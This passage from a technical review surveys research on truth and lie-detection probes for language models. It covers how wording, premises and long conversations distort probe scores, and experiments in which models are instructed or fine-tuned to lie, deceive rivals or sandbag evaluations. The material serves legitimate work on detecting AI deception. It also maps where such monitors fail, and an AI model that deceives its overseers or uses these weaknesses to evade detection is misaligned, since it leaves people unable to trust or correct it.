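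perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it).

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, texts with higher perplexity shared fewer word sequences with that data.

On simple true-or-false statements with Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes began with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. Nonlinear probes declined at about the same rate. The researchers also asked the model, after six worked examples, whether each statement was true, and altered wording made these judgements decline faster than the probes did. Performance also declined on the other datasets, most steeply on MMLU.

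The effect persisted when Haller and colleagues repeated the test on only those MMLU questions that Llama answered correctly in their original form. AUROC was higher throughout than on the full set, but it fell at least as fast.

Larger models weren't clearly more robust. The nonlinear probe lost accuracy fastest on Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and slowest on Gemma-3 4B, one of the smaller ones. But the 70B model's own judgements were slightly more robust than those of smaller Llama models. The probe may cause this discrepancy, since larger models have longer activation vectors, so the probe has to fit more weights from the same number of examples.

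Translation barely raised perplexity, yet it lowered AUROC more than other changes did. A change of wording can therefore make a text harder for a probe to classify without making it much less predictable to the model.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about the templates researchers choose. People don't normally scatter punctuation through a prompt, and Haller and colleagues say that reliable paraphrases in natural but unusual language would be a better test. Some changes may also obscure the meaning, as when a typo in a city's name makes it hard to tell which city the statement is about. The results still indicate a limit on what a better search could achieve. If a probe retrained with labels can't separate the true altered statements from the false ones, CCS is unlikely to do so.

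### Reversed statements

Negating a statement changes very few words but reverses its truth value. When Haller and colleagues retrained the nonlinear probe on negated true-or-false statements, its AUROC was almost the same as on the original statements. They conclude that when a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, the failure comes from the trained probe, not from the model's representation.

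*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes more of the problem to the model. It trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent affirmative and negative statements more similarly.

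The two findings are compatible because a model can represent the truth of both forms clearly but along different directions. The choice of layer also matters, since Poulis and colleagues found the reversal only in Llama's early layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested one layer per model, so a weaker model might have done better at another layer.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS without labels to reversed statements. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, such as a claim that women are effective leaders and a stereotype about why they can't lead. Some pairs differed only by an added "not". Each statement appeared with "Yes" and with "No", which gave four texts per pair.

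A consistent probe should score the safe statement with "Yes" about the same as the harmful one with "No". Write s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement's scores with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ for the harmful statement's scores. The paper's two measures are

polar consistency = ± ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²],

contradiction index = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋.

Polar consistency is positive if both answer words favour the same statement and negative if they favour different ones. Its ideal value is close to zero, despite its name. The contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Scores of s₊ = 0.92, s₋ = 0.08, h₊ = 0.11 and h₋ = 0.89 give a polar consistency of about 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17, both of which are good.

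Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, average results were similar on a dataset of only negated pairs and on one that also included rephrased pairs. The average differences were 0.030 for polar consistency and 0.073 for the contradiction index. When the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the differences were much larger, at 0.274 and 0.322. This suggests that the probes responded to the meaning of "not" rather than only to an extra word there.

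The comparison between datasets is weaker evidence that the probes are robust to rewording. The two datasets could have similar averages even if rewording a particular claim changed the probe's verdict on it. The probes were also trained on both safe and harmful statements, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe trained on one form works on the other. The pairs concern harmful attitudes, many of which are value judgements that can't be simply true or false.

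The measures also need to be read alongside accuracy, because a useless probe can score better on them than an accurate one. A probe that gave every text a score of 0.4 would have a polar consistency of 0 and a contradiction index of 0.32. In the larger models, the layers that separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy had worse median values on both measures, at 0.055 and 0.41. Sadiekh and colleagues partly guard against this by excluding layers with less than 62.5% accuracy from their main comparison.

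### Separating the prompt from the model

Accuracy may differ between two studies because of the model, the template, the questions or a combination of these. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) separated these causes for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Each probe is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs and placed them all around the same tasks.

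Two directions calculated from the same pair of prompts, but from different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of prompts had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions have a similarity very close to zero, so the directions from different pairs do share something. But the choice of prompts affected the direction much more than the choice of tasks did.

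The choice of prompts could reverse the conclusion about whether the probe scores higher on larger models. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of prompts. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies reported correlations of opposite sign, and both values lie within this range.

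To measure each influence, Noël used generalizability theory, a statistical method for measurements that depend on how they are taken. The researcher tests every model with every prompt on every block of test items. Averaging each model's scores over prompts and items shows how much the models differ overall, and averaging each prompt's scores over models and items shows how much the prompts differ. The remaining variation comes from interactions or noise. For example, if model A scores 80 and 60 under two prompts and model B scores 60 and 80, both models average 70 and so do both prompts. All the variation is then an interaction, because which model scores higher depends on the prompt.

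In the Qwen2.5 experiment, differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The interaction between prompt and model was over 13 times as large as the interaction between item and model. The reliability of a comparison between models is

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)),

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₚ and σ²ₘᵢ are the interactions of model with prompt and with item, σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance, k is the number of prompts and n is the number of item blocks. A value of 1 would mean that only real differences between models affect the comparison. With one prompt and one block, the value was 0.018. Adding any number of items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding prompts could raise it to 0.54.

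These figures come from only four models. Noël repeated the experiment on two other series, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. Reliability with one prompt was still low, but ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three series. The proportions are therefore rough, although prompts mattered more than items each time.

Noël points out that researchers also build truthfulness directions from differences between average activations, but didn't test any. Truth probes may depend less on the prompt than the directions Noël did test. In Noël's experiment, the two prompts in a pair are themselves the contrast, so changing them changes what the direction measures. In CCS, the two halves of a contrast pair share a template, and taking the difference cancels whatever the template contributes equally to both. Poulis and colleagues show that the prompt can still have a large effect.

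The same method would work for truth probes. A researcher would run several models through the same templates and questions, train CCS from several random starts, and score every combination by AUROC. The researcher should use labels to fix each probe's sign only once, because choosing it again for each template would hide reversals. Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, were 4 between models, 16 for the interaction of model and template, 1 for the interaction of model and questions, and 4 for the rest. One template and one block of questions would give a reliability of 4/25 = 0.16. Using ten blocks with one template would raise it to 0.20, while using ten templates with one block would raise it to 0.57.

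For a lie detector, comparing statements would be more useful than comparing models. The researcher would put each statement into every template and record the probe's score. If most of the variance lay between true and false statements, the verdicts would stay the same after rewording. A large interaction between statement and template would mean that a new wording could change the verdict on a particular statement, even if overall accuracy stayed the same. Burns and colleagues' standard deviations can't show this, because a probe could be 80% accurate under every template and make different mistakes under each one.

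## Statements placed before the claim being judged

A premise is a statement placed before the claim being judged. It should change a probe's output for that claim if it is relevant, but not otherwise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024, final version 2025) measures how probes respond to relevant and irrelevant premises.

### What the score could mean

When a claim follows a premise, the probe's score could reflect a prior, conditional or marginal judgement. A prior judgement ignores the premise. A conditional judgement assumes that whatever the text asserts is true. A marginal judgement depends on whether the model itself represents the premise as true, regardless of whether the text calls the premise "correct" or "incorrect".

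The researchers count conditional and marginal judgements as equally valid. The difference matters for a lie detector, because a conditional score would rate a false claim as true whenever the earlier text had endorsed it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* similarly notes that an answer can follow faithfully from a false passage and still be factually wrong.

### The texts and the probes

The experiments used Llama-2 7B and 13B, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. EntailmentBank, one of the two datasets, has school science questions and facts that support the right answers. A prompt might ask when New York has its shortest period of daylight, state that December falls in winter there, and then call the answer "June" correct or incorrect. The other dataset, SNLI, uses picture captions as premises, and the model never receives the pictures. Without a premise, the model has no good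 way to judge a claim such as "The children are wet". But some of SNLI's labels can be guessed from the wording of the claims, so a probe can beat chance without using the premise.

The prompts deny a statement by calling it incorrect instead of inserting "not". "Four children are not playing in some water" still implies that there are four children, but calling the original sentence incorrect allows for the possibility that there are three.

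The researchers also wrote versions with irrelevant text. In a corrupted premise, random characters replace the letters of each word. An unrelated premise is a real sentence that shouldn't affect the claim. For SNLI, it describes a different picture, and for EntailmentBank, it is a fact that annotators considered as support for the answer but didn't choose. Some of these facts are close to the topic, so a small effect from them may be reasonable, but random characters should have no effect.

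Two of the probes, logistic regression and the mass-mean probe, learned from labels. The mass-mean probe used the direction from the average false activation to the average true one. The label-free probes were CCS and a new variant, Contrast-Consistent Reflection (CCR). The researchers added CCR because CCS often failed to converge on their data and its directions varied a lot between layers.

CCR looks for a flat boundary in which the two halves of each contrast pair are mirror images. If θ is a direction of length 1 and P is the operation that reflects a point in the boundary at right angles to θ, CCR minimises the average of

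‖x⁺ − Px⁻‖² = ‖x⁺ − x⁻‖² + 4(θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻).

The first term on the right is the same for every direction, so only the product matters. The product is most negative when the two halves lie far from the boundary on opposite sides. A probe that scored everything 0.5 would have a product of zero, so CCR doesn't need a separate confidence loss to rule it out. With centred activations, the average product is the covariance from the earlier comparison of CCS and PCA. CCR therefore shares their vulnerability to distractors that vary more than truth does.

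The researchers trained two versions of each kind of probe, one on claims alone and one on claims that followed an affirmed premise. They tested both versions on claims with no premise and on claims that followed an affirmed, denied, corrupted or unrelated premise.

### The premise effect and four errors

The premise effect is the change in a claim's score when an affirmed, relevant premise comes before it. All four error measures are multiples of this effect, so probes that react strongly to premises can be compared with probes that react weakly.

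In an invented example, a claim scores 0.50 alone and 0.80 after a relevant premise, so the premise effect is 0.30. The claim scores 0.65 after random characters, a change of 0.15. This is half the premise effect, so the error for corrupted text is 0.5. The error for unrelated text works the same way.

The other two errors concern denied premises. The conditional error measures how far a denied premise moves the score in the same direction as the affirmed one, which shouldn't happen if the score is conditional on the text being true. The marginal error measures any difference between the scores after the affirmed and denied premises, since a marginal judgement would be the same for both. If the claim in the example scored 0.50 alone and 0.80 after the affirmed premise, the errors would depend on its score after the denied premise as follows.

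| Score after the denied premise | Conditional error | Marginal error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

A score of 0.40 fits a conditional judgement and 0.80 fits a marginal one. Between 0.50 and 0.80, the two errors add up to 1. A score of 0.90 makes no sense on either reading, because it would mean that a denied premise supports the claim more than an affirmed one does.

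### Irrelevant text moves the score too

The table gives results for Llama-2 7B on EntailmentBank, each from the layer where the probe was most accurate.

| Probe | Trained on | Accuracy | Error, corrupted text | Error, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | claims alone | 71% | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| CCR | claims alone | 63% | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Logistic regression | claims alone | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
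| Mass-mean | claims alone | 89% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| CCS | claims with premises | 91% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| CCR | claims with premises | 87% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | claims with premises | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mass-mean | claims with premises | 89% | 0.51 | 0.61 |

For most probes trained on claims alone, putting random characters or an unrelated sentence before the claim moved the score about as far as the real premise did. The lack of labels in training can't be the main cause, since logistic regression, which uses labels, was 93% accurate and had much the same errors as CCS. The model's own output probabilities were no better, with errors of 0.96 and 0.90.

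A general shift caused by any added text can't explain this either, because the researchers calculate each claim's score from both halves of its contrast pair, and an equal shift in both halves would cancel out. The irrelevant text must have changed the difference between the half that calls the claim correct and the half that calls it incorrect.

However, an error near 1 can result from two large movements or two small ones. When the premise was affirmed, logistic regression trained on claims alone gave supported claims an average score of 0.78 and contradicted claims 0.24, while CCR gave them 0.55 and 0.45. CCR's errors may therefore be high because its probe barely responded to any input.

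Training with premises cut the errors to roughly half in most cases. Some of this gain may come from the way the errors are defined, as the effect of irrelevant text divided by the effect of relevant premises. Probes trained with premises also reacted more strongly to relevant premises, which lowers this ratio even if random characters move the score as far as before. Irrelevant text still had at least about half the effect of relevant text.

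A larger model didn't reliably help. On Llama-2 13B, CCR trained on claims alone reached 94% accuracy, far above its 63% on the 7B model, but random characters moved its scores 1.67 times as far as the real premise did, and 1.80 times as far for logistic regression. Perhaps the larger model already represents the answers to school science questions well, so the premise adds less.

Low errors also don't guarantee a useful probe. When the researchers chose the layer with the lowest errors instead of the highest accuracy, CCS trained on claims alone was only 34% accurate on the 7B model.

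No layer produced a probe that was both better than chance and insensitive to premises. This is evidence against the simple remedy of avoiding unwanted context by finding a layer or direction that encodes the model's judgment of a claim regardless of the surrounding text.

### Whether a denied premise counts

On EntailmentBank, the probes trained with premises came close to making conditional judgements. Their conditional errors on Llama-2 7B were at most 0.08, while their marginal errors were between 1.16 and 1.27. Their scores depended heavily on whether a premise was labelled correct or incorrect in the text.

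Instruction tuning seems to strengthen this tendency. Probes trained on claims alone leaned more towards marginal errors in the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B than in those of the original model. The researchers suggest that the tuned model is more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with what it would otherwise represent. This is plausible for a model trained to follow what a user writes, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the balance of errors also varied with the layer and the dataset.

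### Moving a premise along the direction

These results show that premises affect scores, but not whether the truth direction has any part in how the model uses a premise. To test this, the researchers changed the activations of premises that the text affirmed. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2 13B, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" and at the full stop after it towards "false", by the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then let the model process the rest of the text and scored the claim along the same direction.

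Claims that the premise supported became less likely, and claims that it contradicted became more likely. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for supported claims. Directions from CCR and mass-mean probes had larger effects than those from logistic regression, although logistic regression was often the more accurate classifier.

This result is convincing because the two kinds of claim moved in opposite directions. If the model had merely copied the altered part of the activation from the premise to the claim, both kinds should have moved the same way. The model must have used the premise's position together with its relation to the claim. But ten points is a modest change, so much of a premise's influence probably reaches the claim by other routes.

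### How context changes the direction itself

A premise could also change the direction that separates true from false. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured this in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the researchers subtracted the activation before a false response from the activation before a true one, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. They then compared the two vectors.

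The vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and most similar in the middle ones, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, but they never coincided. In later layers, the angle stayed level for most datasets but grew again for some, including one in which the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

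Context usually lengthened the vectors as well, so true and false responses lay further apart. Relevant passages generally changed the vectors more than irrelevant ones did. This difference was mainly in the angle for larger models and in the length for smaller ones.

This favours the middle layers for a probe that has to work with and without context. However, Adarsh and colleagues got the true and false responses by telling the model to support the statement in one prompt and refute it in the other. Each statement's vector therefore contains the difference between supporting and refuting as well as the difference in truth. The vectors all share the difference between supporting and refuting, which could make them look more alike than the truth directions are.

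### After a long conversation

In a conversation, many statements come before the claim, including the model's own earlier replies. If a probe's score is close to a judgement conditional on those statements, a long exchange that endorses a falsehood should push the score towards that falsehood. This fits the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B for claims about a conversation's subject. Their other experiments show what kind of text causes these reversals.

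The directions reversed both when Gemma replayed a script from another model and when it produced its own side of the conversation. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the text moved from one side to the other. Fiction had much less effect. After a story the user had requested about a civilisation inside the sun, the representations of related claims barely changed.

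Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, meaning that the activations reflect the part the model is playing at that point, not a lasting change in its knowledge. They added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user asked for a review and the model's reply criticised its earlier answers. As expected on this interpretation, the scores for chakra questions moved back towards the right answers, though not far enough to rank them correctly overall. Unexpectedly, the separation between right and wrong answers on general questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

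Context also changes the results of attempts to control a model. Pushing Gemma's activations along a direction that normally made it answer "yes" had the opposite effect on chakra questions after the chakra conversation. On questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after the conversation about consciousness. These findings come from a few conversations, several of them deliberately extreme, and asking the test question may have changed the role the model was playing.

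A probe can also fail just because the claim is too far back in a conversation. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) used labeled data to train probes on Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. Probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended in a falsehood, but poorly when unrelated small talk followed the falsehood.

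Ending every conversation with the same request to consider whether it contained lies greatly improved the results, though it made them slightly worse on some short conversations. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain came from giving all the texts the same ending. This agrees with the earlier evidence on instructions to judge correctness. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each format and topic, so, as they point out, the probe can't be applied directly to a single new conversation.

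The chat format alone does little harm. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements separated true from false statements inside a chat template with an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B. Training on broad, labelled data can also make probes work on much longer texts. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used 152,980 varied transcripts to train probes that detected sabotage in long agent transcripts. To remove bias from the context, they compared the probe scores of "Yes" and "No" replies to a fixed question. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that, for probes in general use, training on long contexts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

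A low score from a label-free truth probe at the end of a conversation is therefore hard to interpret without comparisons. Suppose a claim scores 0.90 alone, 0.30 after a conversation about it, and 0.70 after an unrelated conversation of the same length. A third of the fall would then be unrelated to what the conversation said about the claim. Whether the rest is an error depends on whether the conversation gave good evidence against the claim or merely contradicted it.

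## Tests on models told or trained to state falsehoods

Burns and colleagues noted in 2022 that they had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying. Their prefix seems to have distracted UnifiedQA rather than made it state falsehoods. Researchers have since used more direct ways to make decoder-only models answer wrongly, either instructing them to in the prompt or training them to. Most of these studies used probes trained with labels. Such probes show whether a truth direction is still readable when the model's answer is false, a precondition for finding it without labels.

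### Telling a model to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, under system prompts that told it to be honest or to lie. They kept only statements that a smaller model judged correctly with high confidence, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance. Accuracy was over 95% under the best honest prompts and often below 5% under the best lying prompts. To score that far below 50%, the model must work out the right answer before giving the wrong one.

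Whether the model lied depended on the prompt's wording. When the system prompt told it to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, the model still answered 91% of questions about scientific facts correctly. When the prompt told it to answer "in a lying manner", accuracy fell to 2.5%. Campbell and colleagues also had to write the start of the model's reply, such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". Without this opening, the lying prompts mostly made the model favour "False", whatever the statement.

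Campbell and colleagues trained supervised probes, each using the activations of a single attention head, under an honest or a lying prompt and tested them under the other. Up to about layer 23 of 80, a fair number of probes transferred with accuracies of up to 90%, and the honest and lying directions were similar. In later layers, the accuracy of many probes fell to as low as 10%, and the two directions were opposite. A probe with 10% accuracy still carries information about the truth, because reversing its answers would make it 90% accurate.

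The researchers copied activations from an honest run into a lying run on the same statement to find out which layers caused the false answers. Copying the attention heads' activations in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then used 50 statements to pick the 46 heads in these layers that mattered most, and copying only those heads' activations raised accuracy to 83%. Copying the same heads' activations from a lying run into an honest one lowered accuracy from 96% to 20%.

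The same heads worked under other lying prompts and on other topics, though not equally well. With one pair of prompts, accuracy on chemical elements rose from 15% to only 46%, which could mean that the copied activations disrupted the model instead of restoring its honest answer. The experiment can't show that the heads only reverse the truth, because the copied activations may already contain the honest run's answer.

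### What a probe learns from honest answers

A small invented example explains why a truth probe can reverse in later layers even if the model still represents the truth. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 if the model is about to answer "True" and −1 if "False". Suppose that the activation is

x = g·t·u₁ + d·a·u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are at right angles and g and d are the sizes of the two terms. Under an honest prompt, a = t. A labelled probe that points from the average false activation to the average true one then has the direction g·u₁ + d·u₂. Under a lying prompt, a = −t, and the honest probe gives a score of

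(g² − d²)·t.

If g = 1 and d = 0.5, the score is 0.75t, and the probe classifies every statement correctly. If d = 2, the score is −3t, and the probe gets every statement wrong, although the truth term hasn't changed. A probe trained under the lying prompt would have the direction g·u₁ − d·u₂. Its cosine similarity with the original probe's direction is (g² − d²)/(g² + d²), which is 0.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second. This matches what Campbell and colleagues found if the answer term becomes larger than the truth term around layer 23.

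Training a separate probe for each prompt hides this reversal. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. The label was the answer the prompt called for, so under the deceptive prompt it was the opposite of the truth. They tested each probe on new topics and kinds of sentence under the same prompt it was trained on. At layer 16 of Llama, the better of their two methods was 83% accurate under the truthful prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one.

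Long and colleagues' probes support their conclusion that the factual signal survives under all three prompts. A probe for the opposite of the truth becomes a truth probe when its sign is reversed, so the truth was readable under each prompt. Long and colleagues infer the signal's survival from a different claim, that one boundary in the middle layers works under all three prompts. Their probes don't support that claim, because they were trained separately and could have had quite different directions.

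They also found that deceptive instructions shifted Llama's average activations sharply between layers 10 and 16, while truthful and neutral instructions gave similar averages. They measured this with sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation with a small number of active features. An average over all statements includes everything the instruction changes, such as the model's representation of being told to deceive, so it doesn't isolate the truth direction.

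Their plots bear more directly on label-free methods. Along the top two principal components, true and false statements about cities formed separate groups under all three prompts. On two more varied sets of claims, they stayed mixed at every layer. Labels could still find the answer there, but it wasn't among the largest sources of variation. (These plots used ordinary activations. PCA on contrast differences removes much of the variation in topic and might do better.)

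The deceptive prompt also affected some models much more than others. It cut accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Mistral-7B still answered 92% correctly. A prompt that hardly changes a model's answers, like this one on Mistral-7B or the 2022 prefix, can't test a probe.

### Honest examples leave the label ambiguous

Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a probe trained only on honest answers could be detecting either the truth or the answer the model is supposed to give. The two labels are identical in every training example, so the training data can't show which one the probe learned. On examples where the model is supposed to lie, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

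The experiment used a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, so the probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next. Jayabahu trained some models by rewarding this behaviour and used the system prompt to tell others to deceive rivals. All the probes used labels.

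| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC on rivals, trained on allies | AUROC on rivals, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

These results come from the final layer. A probe that also had labelled examples of deception ranked every test case correctly, so the AUROC of 0.006 alone does not show that training taught Gemma to hide the truth. The last row fits the invented example. If the model gives every rival the same answer, a is constant and shifts all the scores equally, so the truth term still ranks them correctly.

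Training on both roles also gave the probe about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. A bigger limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. When the models had to infer the bit instead, none of them deceived reliably.

Jayabahu then had Llama-3.1-8B play a simpler version of the game under 15 differently worded system prompts, without further training. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on the ally examples for each prompt, AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on the allies under one prompt and applied to the other 14, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one wording, the probe trained on that prompt had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals and the transferred probe had 0.986, though both were 100% accurate on allies.

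Much of the apparent effect of wording therefore came from retraining the probe. This complicates the advice to retrain when the truth direction moves, because retraining only on honest examples can replace a truth probe with an answer probe. Accuracy on honest examples won't reveal the change.

### Models trained to err for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at EleutherAI, is the most thorough comparison of label-free and labelled probes on models trained to state falsehoods. The researchers fine-tuned eight decoder-only models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 datasets each. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, they learned to accept a result in "Bob" prompts only if it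 was the true sum with its first digit raised by one.

The main tests trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The label-free methods were CCS and PCA on contrast differences, with labels from the training prompts used only to decide which end of the direction meant "true". Mallen and colleagues report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

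The recovered share measures how far a probe's AUROC rises from a floor toward a ceiling. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the true labels, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels and tested on Alice's prompts. The floor averaged about 0.53 and the ceiling about 0.89, so a recovered share of 66% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77. In a harder version, the probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

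| Probe | Labels in training | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All prompts to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | yes | 89% | 75% | not tested |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | yes | 85% | 72% | not tested |
| CCS | no | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast differences | no | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The label-free probes did clearly better than the model's false answers but worse than the labelled probes, by an amount that depended on the task. In the harder test, CCS recovered 93% on product reviews, about the same as logistic regression. On judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, CCS recovered only 35%, while logistic regression recovered 86%.

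In later layers, some labelled probes that were excellent on Alice's prompts followed Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. CCS and PCA rarely did this, and their accuracy on Bob's prompts was close to what their accuracy on Alice's would predict. Mallen and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of the label-free methods. To avoid the late layers, they read activations at the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing.

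The last column is closest to the intended use of CCS, which is on questions that nobody can label. Using all the prompts made both methods much worse. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

The invented example suggests a reason. Add a distractor of size e that is unrelated to both the truth and the answer. On Alice's prompts, truth and answer coincide, so their terms combine into one direction with a variance proportional to g² + d². If Bob always gave the opposite answer and had half the prompts, truth and answer would be unrelated in the mixture, and their variances would be g² and d² separately. With g = 1, d = 0.8 and e = 1.2, the figures on Alice's prompts are 1.64 for truth and 1.44 for the distractor, so PCA finds a direction that also works for Bob. In the mixture, they are 1 for truth, 0.64 for the answer and 1.44 for the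 distractor, and PCA finds the distractor. (Bob's actual errors weren't exact opposites, so the real case is messier.)

### A mixture of templates

Mallen and colleagues also tested the effect of wording, using Mistral 7B. In one version, each question used a template chosen at random from at least ten that differed in style and sentence structure. In another, the varied text always ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" The table gives recovered shares on Bob's hard questions.

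| Probe | Training prompts | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed text, same final question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| PCA on contrast differences | Alice, easy | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| CCS | all | 23% | −5% | 39% |
| PCA on contrast differences | all | 35% | −5% | 67% |

Mixed templates removed almost all the benefit of the label-free methods but hardly affected the labelled probe. The model's own performance also stayed about the same, so harder questions don't explain the drop. Like the random word that Farquhar and colleagues added, a randomly chosen template varies from question to question and may affect how the model represents the answer. Ending every prompt with the same question recovered most of the loss, and PCA then slightly outperformed the labelled probe when trained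 on all the prompts.

These figures come from one model, but they show a failure due to missing labels more clearly than most experiments on wording, because all the probes in each column used the same templates. They also concern ordinary variation in style, not an opinion or an instruction to lie.

Two features of the design limit what the results can show about lying. First, several templates ask what Bob thinks, as in "Does Bob think that" a city is the capital of a region. An answer that is wrong about the region may be right about Bob, the same ambiguity as in the Alice experiments on Chinchilla. Second, the models were fine-tuned to answer after the prompt, but contrast pairs add an answer to the prompt and the probe reads the activation there, a position the fine-tuning never covered.

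The same probes could also flag prompts on which the model behaved unusually, without being used to recover the truth. Mallen and colleagues combined each probe's scores from all layers and measured how far they lay from the normal pattern on Alice's easy questions. With CCS scores, this method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the best probes trained with labels. The detector did worst on the datasets where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so it wasn't just responding to Bob's name.

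### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

Recent lie detectors are mostly trained on contrasting instructions rather than on true and false statements. The best-known is a labelled probe published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. Its training data pairs each true statement with two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other telling it to pretend to be dishonest. The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement. It ignores the statement's last five tokens so that it learns the instruction's effect rather than whether the statement turns out to be true.

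This probe worked well on some very different prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on evaluations. But it also flagged honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the true statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and each of the other three factors for at most 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how varied the instructions were, but Noël found a similar pattern in experiments on evaluation awareness with a different kind of probe.

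The best instructions also depended on the kind of deception. Over ten test datasets, all with prompts unlike those used in training, the default instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small labelled validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit rather than a realistic estimate.

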